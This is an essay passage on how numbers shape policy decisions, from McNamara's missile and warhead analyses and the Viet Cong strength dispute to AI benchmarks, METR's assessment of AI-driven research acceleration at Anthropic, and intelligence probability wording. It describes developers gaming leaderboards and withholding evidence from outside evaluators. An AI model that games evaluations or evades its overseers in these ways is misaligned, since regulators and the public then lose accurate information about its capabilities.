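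*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the fiscal 1968 budget, compared the silo-based Minuteman II missile with the submarine-based Polaris A-3. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. For reliable missiles on alert alone, the costs were $6.2 million and $31.8 million, so Polaris looked about five times as expensive.

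But missiles meant for retaliation have to survive the enemy's first strike. The cost of each surviving thousand pounds would rise to $6.9 million for Minuteman after a light Soviet attack and $62 million after a heavy one. Polaris would stay at $31.8 million because neither attack would reach the submarines at sea. These figures imply that about 90% of the Minuteman force on alert would survive the light attack and 10% the heavy one. If *s* is the surviving share, Minuteman costs 6.2/*s*, which equals 31.8 when *s* is about 0.2. To choose the better missile, the planners therefore had to judge only whether more or less than a fifth of the silo missiles would survive, not exactly how the Soviets would attack.

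Acquisition Talk's *If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (2021) quotes a passage from the book in which Senator Mundt complains that Congress has to choose between defence systems although its members "are not the experts in defense". Enthoven and Smith found it ironic that some members didn't seem to want the more useful information PPBS was giving Congress. But the senator had a point, because more information helps only if the people who receive it can use it.

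### How many warheads were enough

The office's most famous calculation concerned the size of the nuclear arsenal. American policy rested on "assured destruction", the ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. According to the U.S. State Department's note on the book, officials decided that killing 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry would be enough. Enthoven and Smith reported that 100 delivered warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industry. Two hundred warheads would kill 21% and destroy 72%. The second hundred added only 13 percentage points of industrial damage, compared with 59 for the first.

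The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* reproduces a longer table that McNamara used in the 1960s, with somewhat different estimates. The figures below assume that Soviet citizens have little protection from fallout. The last column is the additional deaths in each row divided by the additional warheads.

| Delivered one-megaton warheads | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry | Deaths per additional warhead |
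|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

The returns fall because an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible strikes the biggest cities first. McNamara explained that beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads would raise the share of industry destroyed by only three percentage points. It would also kill another 26 million people, but assured destruction did not require those deaths.

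The calculation helped McNamara limit the missile force. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that the Pentagon cut the planned number of Minuteman missiles from 2,000 to 1,600 and then to 1,000. The arsenal still had to be much larger than the figures in the table, since some weapons would fail and a Soviet strike would destroy others. McNamara's staff wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. His adviser William Kaufmann later called the policy "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. So the table may have justified a limit that McNamara already wanted, but it still gave him an answer to the Air Force, which could always name another target.

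Neglecting fire would not have undermined this particular conclusion. If the table left out deaths from fire, as the war plan did, each warhead would kill more people than the table shows, and fewer would be enough.

### What the critics said

American Heritage attributes part of the hostility toward the analysts to their youth and "occasional lack of tact". The more serious critics accepted that analysis was useful and asked what its limits were.

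James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became defence secretary, thought people had wasted too much effort arguing about whether cost-effectiveness analysis was desirable in principle. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967), he asked how it would fare in a highly political setting. He argued that the Pentagon's structure had made PPBS relatively easy to introduce, and that civilian programmes, where politics mattered more, might not follow the Pentagon's example closely. He still expected analysis to sharpen the debate. AI policy looks more like the civilian programmes, since it involves many departments and companies with no common objective and no one in McNamara's position to direct them.

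The economist Schelling (1968), in *PPBS and foreign affairs*, made a similar point about diplomacy, where hard choices "must often be based on judgment rather than analysis". But in the same passage he described a world changing so fast that memory and experience soon go out of date. That is a problem for judgement too, because judgement relies mostly on experience.

Another objection is that the warhead table measured destruction, while the policy was about deterrence. A Brookings paper (2012) calls the method "comforting and convenient" because it seems to settle how much is enough "with apparent mathematical precision". No table of casualties could show what Soviet leaders were willing to risk. Better estimates of the deaths would also not have answered Schlesinger's criticism, made as defence secretary in 1974, that a threat to destroy all of an opponent's cities in response to a lesser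 attack had almost no credibility.

McNamara knew that the standard was a judgement. In a 1962 memo to President Kennedy, quoted by the Natural Resources Defense Council, he wrote that the question of how much destruction was necessary "cannot be answered precisely". He then suggested 25% of the population and more than two-thirds of industry, which was stricter than the later standard. Interpolating between the rows of his table, I estimate that killing 25% of the population would take about 330 delivered warheads, compared with about 220 for 20%. The table could be used to estimate how many warheads each standard required, but not to decide which standard was right.

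The inputs could also be badly wrong. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have at most 700 intercontinental missiles in service by 1970, but it had 1,440, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The forecast mattered because the number of American silos that would survive an attack depended on how many missiles the Soviets had. The CIA's analysts had reasoned mainly from Soviet intentions, believing that Moscow would not try to match the United States, which could always outbuild it. Their estimate was an informal judgement with a number attached. Critics of numbers could cite it as false precision, but defenders of measurement have about as much right to cite it for their own side.

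### Why intuition falls behind exponential growth

Intuition is especially unreliable when something grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor in each period. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so that it reaches 4 after a year. Someone who thinks in straight lines expects it to gain another 3 in the second year and predicts 7, but it reaches 16. After three years, the straight-line forecast is 10 and the actual figure is 64.

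Psychologists call this tendency exponential-growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate it five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often guessed less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

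Later research gave more reason to think the bias can be corrected. In March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think the virus was spreading linearly. Helping people avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing. The bias can therefore affect what people want a government to do, and a suitable explanation can sometimes reduce it. Neither study tested ministers or asked about AI, but there is no obvious reason why holding office would make someone better at estimating exponential growth.

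These experiments suggest that giving leaders more data would not be enough. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had five accurate figures in front of them and still went badly wrong. They needed to calculate, or have someone calculate for them.

Thinking in straight lines is also only a mistake if the exponential growth continues. If the quantity in the example levels off at 8, the straight-line forecast of 7 for the second year is much closer than the exponential forecast of 16. Forecasters often can't tell from early figures whether growth will continue or level off, because growth that later slows can look exponential at first.

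### A poor test or none

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, David Manheim applies this view to AI. Manheim grants most of what critics say about AI testing, including that a score of 90% may have no clear meaning and that comparisons with "human level" depend on whether the humans were experts or undergraduates. But Manheim argues that people can fail by ignoring evaluations as well as by trusting them, and accuses two groups of ignoring them: people who keep finding reasons to dismiss AI's growing abilities, and people who insist that today's models already prove their predictions of superhuman general AI.

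Manheim argues that imperfect evaluations are far better for policymakers than policy without evidence, which is very common. Policymakers who give up on testing will rely on "vibes" or on a default such as letting the industry regulate itself. Manheim also cites the saying that the first data point is the most valuable. A government that knows nothing about a model learns more from one rough test than from a small improvement to a good test.

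Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would do £10 million of harm without safeguards, and safeguards that prevent all of it cost £2 million. With no test, the official should pay for the safeguards, because they cost less than the £3 million of harm expected without them.

Now suppose a mediocre test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. If the official requires safeguards only when the test flags the model, there is a 35% chance of paying £2 million and a 9% chance of suffering £10 million of harm. The expected cost is £1.6 million, so even this test saves £400,000 on average.

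If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, following it in the same way costs £2.32 million on average, which is worse than having no test. An official who knew how weak the test was would pay for safeguards whatever the result, so it would do neither good nor harm. The damage comes from trusting the test too much. This supports Manheim's claim that even bad evaluations provide some information, but it also shows why his qualification matters. He says this is especially true when the people receiving the results understand them, which is difficult when so few benchmarks come with any estimate of their own error.

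Manheim lists three things that would make evaluations useful. Readers need to know exactly what the testers did, and many companies don't publish enough for anyone to tell. Readers also need context, such as how the result compares with earlier models and what danger it implies. Finally, the result has to be able to change a decision, since information that can't is "in a formal sense valueless". The 40% test doesn't meet this last condition, because a well-informed official would buy the safeguards whatever the result.

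Some of these aims conflict. Auditors may have to keep a test secret so that developers can't train for it, but then the public and policymakers can't inspect it. Manheim, who has helped lead an effort to agree on better testing practices, accepts such trade-offs as part of the work. The essay doesn't count how often officials who ignored evaluations went wrong, so its case rests more on reasoning about information than on evidence from past decisions.

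### What a trend line leaves out

Philip Fox thinks a policymaker with time for only one indicator should probably follow METR's graph of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. When Fox wrote, the best model could complete tasks of about 12 hours, though this estimate was uncertain. Fox argued that it hardly mattered whether the true value was 12 or 16, as long as the exponential trend continued.

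The rate of progress matters far more than whether AI can now handle 12-hour or 16-hour tasks. Fox gives a long-run doubling time of about seven months, at which AI would go from 12-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in about three months. Fox also describes a faster trend since 2024, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. Over two years, the slower rate would turn 12 hours into about 130, or roughly three working weeks, and the faster rate would turn it into about 1,400, or most of a working year. A leader who watches only the latest measurement misses nearly all of this difference.

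The same calculation shows that a mistake about the slope can distort the forecast far more than a mistake about the starting point. Halving the doubling time raises the two-year forecast more than tenfold, whereas moving the starting point from 12 to 16 hours raises it by a third. Fox acknowledges that breakthroughs, which could make the curve steeper still, are hard to anticipate. Watching the slope is good advice, provided the official considers several plausible slopes.

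Even knowing the exact rate of AI progress would leave most of a decision open. Narayan reported to Parliament that AI hacking ability was doubling every five months. One official could treat that as a reason to spend more on defending hospitals, and another as a reason to restrict the release of new models. A third, who buys security software, might reasonably delay a purchase because better software will be available soon. Each of them needs to know how large the benefits and drawbacks of the available options are, which the trend doesn't show.

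The trend is more useful for timing. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the models the law governs will by then complete tasks about six times as long as today's models can, or about 35 times as long if it doubles every three and a half months. In either case, legislators would be unwise to write rules around what current models can do. An official relying on intuition could easily miss this, but reaching that conclusion requires knowing how long the law will take as well as how fast AI is improving.

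McNamara's warhead table was a better guide to action than an AI trend graph because its first column was the number of warheads, which he controlled. He could see what another 400 would add and decide against buying them. The horizontal axis of an AI trend graph shows when companies release their models, which most ministers can't control. A minister deciding how much to spend on cyber defence would need a graph of expected harm against spending, which is much harder to draw.

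## The case that incentives cause the error

AI companies decide when to release their models and may keep the strongest ones in-house for months. They also run many of the tests behind AI trend graphs and choose which results to publish. People who blame incentives think this control explains most of what leaders get wrong about AI. On their view, a minister who distrusts numbers and asks for a briefing instead will make much the same mistakes, because people with the same interests prepare the briefing.

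Interested parties can mislead leaders by gaming metrics, but they can also do it with accurate figures. They can choose a convenient definition, or publish one result and withhold another.

### Why officials want numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that government officials turn to numbers when their own authority is weak and outsiders suspect them of favouritism. An unelected official under attack needs a rule that seems to leave no room for bias, whereas a respected professional can appeal to experience. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He doubted that governments came to rely on calculation simply by copying the sciences, where measurement had worked so well.

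His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. From 1936 the law required the benefits of a federal flood project to exceed its costs, and at first the Corps had a lot of freedom to decide what counted as a benefit. Railroads, electric utilities and rival government agencies attacked its figures whenever a dam threatened their interests, and the Corps responded with stricter and more uniform methods. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they came from elite schools and had secure standing, so they could rely more on their own judgment.

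Porter did not think such numbers were fake. A published rule also constrains the official who adopts it, which can make a decision fairer. Porter's thesis fits McNamara's warhead table, which Kaufmann described as a device for fending off the Air Force. It fits McNamara himself less well, since he was one of the most powerful men in Washington and liked numbers anyway.

A minister is in much the same position as the Corps if they can't test an AI model and their critics suspect the government of being too close to the industry. The minister needs a figure that looks impartial and may care less about what it leaves out, which gives an advantage to whoever supplies the figure.

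### Counting the Viet Cong

The American strategy of attrition in Vietnam required figures for the enemy's losses and strength. Body counts measured losses, and MACV, General Westmoreland's headquarters in Saigon, kept an estimate of strength called the order of battle. In 1967 this estimate was just under 300,000, including regular soldiers, supply troops, guerrillas, village militia and political organizers.

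Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, came to doubt the estimate while studying Viet Cong morale. So many guerrillas were deserting that a force of the official size should have been shrinking fast. In 1966 he read a captured document that put the number of guerrillas and militia in Binh Dinh province at about 50,000. MACV's figure was 4,500. After checking other documents and the records of defectors, Adams concluded that the true total was probably at least twice the official one. Some of MACV's own intelligence officers agreed with him.

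In 1967 the agencies had to agree on one set of figures for an intelligence estimate that would go to President Johnson. Much of the argument was about the self-defence militia, part-timers who guarded villages or worked secretly in areas under government control. MACV wanted to leave them out of the count because they were poorly armed, included many women, teenagers and old men, and could not take part in an offensive. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and traps that killed American soldiers. Either position was defensible, depending on how the total would be used.

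Cables from that summer show that MACV had another reason. In August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned that including the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the press had been given a figure of about 299,000. He wrote that the command had been projecting "an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion however the new figure was explained. In September George Carver, who led the CIA's side of the talks, cabled from Saigon that Westmoreland seemed to have ordered his staff not to go above 300,000. With an election a year away, Johnson also wanted evidence of progress.

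The CIA then gave way. The estimate of November 1967 divided the enemy as follows:

| Group | Estimated number | Included in the military total |
|---|---:|---|
| Regular soldiers | 118,000 | Yes |
| Supply and administrative troops | 35,000–40,000 | Yes |
| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | Yes |
| Political organizers | 75,000–85,000 | No |
| Self-defence militia | None given | No |

The military total came to between 223,000 and 248,000. Anyone who compared it with the earlier 299,000 would have thought the enemy was shrinking, but much of the difference came from moving the organizers to a separate line and removing the militia. Adding both groups back, with the militia at the 120,000 to 130,000 that Abrams's figures imply, gives a range of about 420,000 to 460,000.

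The new definition also distorted the attrition rate, because the body count could still include dead militia. Suppose 50,000 enemy fighters die in a year, 15,000 of them militia. Dividing all 50,000 deaths by a force of 240,000 that excludes militia gives a loss rate of 21%, but that force lost only 35,000 soldiers, or 15%.

Later that November, Westmoreland told reporters in Washington that the end was beginning "to come into view". The Tet Offensive followed in January, and American intelligence then moved towards the CIA's higher numbers. Adams published his account in 1975. In 1982 a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of conspiring to hide the enemy's strength, and he sued for $120 million. He dropped the case in 1985, shortly before it went to the jury, without getting any money or a retraction.

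The cables are good evidence that interests shaped the total, but it's less clear who was misled. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, testified at the trial that the president had known about the dispute, so the public and Congress were probably more misled than he was. A higher total might not have helped anyone foresee Tet, since the militia did little of the attacking.

The estimate mentioned the militia in words but gave no number for them. A reader who cared only about the total would have ignored them, which is the McNamara fallacy. MACV's interest in a low figure therefore combined with readers' habit of ignoring whatever lacked a number, and both were to blame.

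### Leaderboards

AI companies have a commercial interest in ranking high. For years the best-known ranking of chatbots came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

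Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. This practice raises scores even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 20 points above the model's true rating. New votes after release should gradually correct the error, but only after the launch-day headlines have appeared.

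The large developers also got more of the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the total and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. This data is useful for training. When the researchers increased the share of arena data in one model's training from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site's operators objected that one developer's decision to submit more models did not make the site unfair to others. They may be right, but the extra submissions make the ratings harder to compare, and Koyejo warned that unequal chances to train for a test can spoil even a ranking.

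Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitting that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. They also discuss FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI cited its o3 model's score on FrontierMath as a breakthrough. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and it had agreed with Epoch AI to keep the partnership secret until then. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had no good way to rule out that o3's score was wrong, though none of this shows that it was.

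Branford and Kraft's larger argument is about power. High scores bring prestige, citations, customers and public trust. Competing for high scores has become so expensive that these rewards go mostly to rich, industry-funded laboratories. Other researchers then have to work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Branford and Kraft use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice to argue that this can harm smaller laboratories and marginalized users even when everyone involved behaves defensibly. They suspect that companies oversell their results for economic and political reasons, and that this makes AI look too difficult for policymakers to question.

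This helps explain why the same few benchmarks keep appearing in briefings. It does not fully explain leaders' errors, because a company can profit from a true claim as easily as from a false one. The fact that a laboratory gains when people believe its model reasons well is a reason to check the claim, but it is little evidence of whether the claim is true.

### Who pays for a good test

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use an economic model to explain why good tests are scarce. In the model, a system's score is *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is its true quality, *ξ* a systematic bias, *ε* random error and *B* the validity of the benchmark. Halving the validity therefore doubles the typical random error in the score. Saturation and leaks lower the validity over time, because a question is most informative when it is new to the models and about as hard as the best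 of them can manage.

Keeping a benchmark useful takes a steady supply of harder questions, which few experts can write. The people who pay for these questions get only part of the benefit. Suppose a new question costs £5,000 and is worth £20,000 in total to the regulators, customers and researchers who rely on the test. A producer who can capture only a tenth of that value, or £2,000, won't commission the question.

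Companies have an incentive to spend money on influencing a test, such as by pressing for questions that suit their own models, and the incentive grows with the importance of the score. Esposito and Zhang think the most common method is probably selection, such as deciding which abilities a benchmark covers and when to retire it. MACV's treatment of the militia was the same kind of selection. Regulators who attach legal consequences to a benchmark also make it more profitable to capture.

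Testing on more questions reduces *ε*, but the bias *ξ* remains if the company chose which kinds of question to include.

The model's conclusions follow from its assumptions about the direction of each factor's effect, and Esposito and Zhang do not measure the size of any of these effects in practice. Their evidence comes from pay records for more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. That fits the claim that experts who can write hard questions are scarce. But micro1 sells this kind of labour, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and the paper's argument about incentives applies to its own data too.

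### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

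METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the private figures partly public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the work and could refuse individual requests.

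Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

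These figures do not measure how fast individual researchers work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with progress only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power for training, and METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computing. Better methods would then have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power requires four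 to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra puts the figure nearer ten by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

An adviser could therefore quote twelve to alarm a minister or 1.1 to reassure them, and both are real figures from the same inquiry.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but the public cannot examine its reasons. The terms of access let Anthropic remove anything not already public, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

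This reason is plausible, because a description of what makes research faster would help rivals copy it, and people who fear a race between laboratories might want that description kept secret. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material safety alone would have justified removing. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

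Withheld models matter as well as withheld documents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that this reading fails once the unreleased models are included. An official who carefully plots every released model can therefore underestimate the pace of progress because the company has withheld its latest models.

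### A theory that can explain anything

The main difficulty with blaming incentives is that they can favor both high and low estimates, as Anthropic's did. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and investors might welcome signs that its research was accelerating. It also had reasons to prefer a low number. Its safety policy sets a threshold at roughly doubled progress due to AI, and METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A critic could have called the result advertising if METR had reported a factor of three, or concealment if it had reported 1.1.

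A critic testing the theory has to say in advance who controls a figure, what they want it to be and in which direction it will therefore be wrong. The theory passes this test fairly well in the Viet Cong dispute. MACV plainly wanted a low total, the total came out low, and the cables record the motive. Private documents are especially useful because an incentive to mislead should produce a gap between what people believe and what they publish, while an honest mistake appears in both. There was a small gap in Anthropic's August report, and it concerned emphasis more than the estimate itself.

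A government could test whether incentives cause the error by comparing officials who get their AI figures from vendors with officials who get them from a public institute, and checking both groups' predictions a year later. If both groups were equally wrong in the same direction, vendors' control of the figures could explain little of the error. If only the officials using vendor figures made mistakes that favoured the vendors, the theory would have strong support.

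Nobody seems to have made this comparison, but people with no obvious reason to forecast low have often done so. AISI expected its hardest cyber range to last longer than it did. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the outside forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The CIA's forecast of Soviet missiles was less than half the true number, even though rivals in the Air Force would have welcomed a higher one.

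These examples show that independent experts can underestimate rapid growth without any influence from a company, though they don't show how common such errors are. AISI and METR need the companies' cooperation, so a defender of the theory could argue that neither is truly independent. But if no tester counts as independent, no evidence could count against the theory.

### What independent testers can do

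Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can examine evidence the company can't publish and report their conclusions. Anthropic requires that they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR falls well short of being one. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges compares this with the stricter rules for accountants, and adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw all of METR's authority.

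The criticism of METR's authority is stronger than the criticism of its judgement, because METR does not simply repeat what its host, Anthropic, wants. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR published a higher estimate than Anthropic's public wording had suggested.

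But METR can't force companies to cooperate. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. A tester can therefore be entirely honest about what it sees and still have a reason not to press too hard for information the company withholds.

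Legislators can demand documents that a nonprofit cannot. White refused on 4 December, and Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee, replied the same day by asking for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy may be a reason not to publish a document but doesn't prevent a company from showing it privately to a committee. Anthropic's stated reason is weak here because a parliamentary committee is not a rival developer, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The committee would still need people who can interpret pages of training data, the same difficulty Senator Mundt raised about weapons in McNamara's day.

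### Releasing every answer

A different remedy is to publish more of the data behind a score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release each question, the model's answer, its mark and the test conditions. Most evaluators publish only the total and discard the rest. To show that the idea is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

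With this information, outsiders can find faults that a total score hides. If weak models usually answer a question correctly and strong models usually miss it, the answer key may well be wrong, or the question may reward a shortcut. Outsiders can also look for contamination by comparing a model's answers to old and new questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with GPT-4. Two models that both score 80% may fail on completely different subjects, which matters a great deal to a hospital or ministry choosing between them.

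Publishing questions also makes it easier to train on them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, releasing live questions lowers a benchmark's validity, while openness about procedures raises it. They propose keeping the live questions secret but publishing who wrote them, how the testers check for leaks and how close the test is to saturation. They also propose independent governance and public money to pay for replacement questions. Testers could satisfy much of both proposals by letting trusted auditors see the live questions and releasing everything about a set once they retire it.

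Neither proposal would have revealed Meta's 27 private versions. A company could publish every answer from its best version without disclosing the other 26. Singh and colleagues therefore proposed a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores after submission. Medicine has a similar problem, so researchers register clinical trials before starting them, which lets others notice when results fail to appear. A similar register for AI tests would let an official ask how many results a company had before it chose the one in the briefing, though companies could still keep models private.

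## Experiments on whether figures make officials overconfident

Even if a company registered every AI test and published every answer, its figures might still make an official too sure of a decision. Intelligence agencies have worried about something similar for decades. Their analysts have to say how likely events are, and many avoid percentages for fear that readers will mistake a guess for a measurement. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies explained that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

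Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, called this worry the "illusions of rigor" thesis and ran what they believed was its first direct test. They compared percentages with words such as "likely", which officials usually get instead. Such words also cause problems, as an American intelligence official discovered in 1951.

### What "serious possibility" meant

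In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at 65%, which startled the planner because he and his colleagues had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the wording.

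*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this. They drew up a table in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events nobody could put odds on, and banned adjectives in front of it.

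The table never became standard. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that it gave ordinary language a bogus precision. They also said that many readers would ignore the definitions however carefully a writer followed them, and Kent admitted they were right. American intelligence later adopted official ranges for such words, but as late as 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts in a memorandum not to use percentages.

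Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to find out what odds they attached to expressions such as "probably". Most respondents agreed closely on "probably". The most common answer was 75% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, and at least 86% of each group came within ten points of their group's figure. Only about half of each group were that close together on "serious possibility", and agreement on "we believe" was little better. Policy officers also tended to attach lower odds to the expressions than analysts did. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. The survey was informal, and people who disliked the exercise may not have replied, so the real disagreement could have been wider.

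Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount a more serious misunderstanding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners privately agreed that its chance of success was about 30%. In a written report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Vague words can therefore also make a leader too confident. The same problem affects AI reports. When Anthropic wrote that it "seems plausible" that AI had more than doubled the pace of its research, one reader could have taken this to mean a 20% chance and another a 60% chance.

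### Percentages and the decision to act

Friedman and colleagues ran their experiments in August 2015 on 407 students at two American military colleges. Most were officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

These officials read invented scenarios, including one about a raid to free three aid workers held hostage in Syria. In the middling version, some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound, and that if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others, chosen at random, read 65% and 80% instead. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information.

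Among the 199 officials at Air University, who saw only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Both differences are nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. They are evidence against the idea that numbers encourage rash action.

The results from the National War College are weaker. The 208 officials rated three scenarios, and percentages lowered their support by an average of only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The middling version of the hostage scenario again produced a clear drop, of 0.92 points, but no other version of any scenario did. So percentages made two separate groups of officials more cautious about one raid and had no clear effect on the other decisions.

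The reason may be that only readers who have the numbers can work out the raid's overall chance of success. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds encouraging, but 65% of 80% is 52%, so the raid would fail almost half the time. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they left open the possibility that officials are just reluctant to act on numerical judgements.

Caution is also different from confidence, and participants who read percentages reported slightly more confidence in their decisions, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups in the hostage scenario read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. An official who sees only a benchmark score gets no such warning and might react differently.

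### Officials who produce the numbers

In the second experiment, officials made estimates themselves. The War College group answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages, and others had to choose from seven expressions that ran from "remote" to "almost certain".

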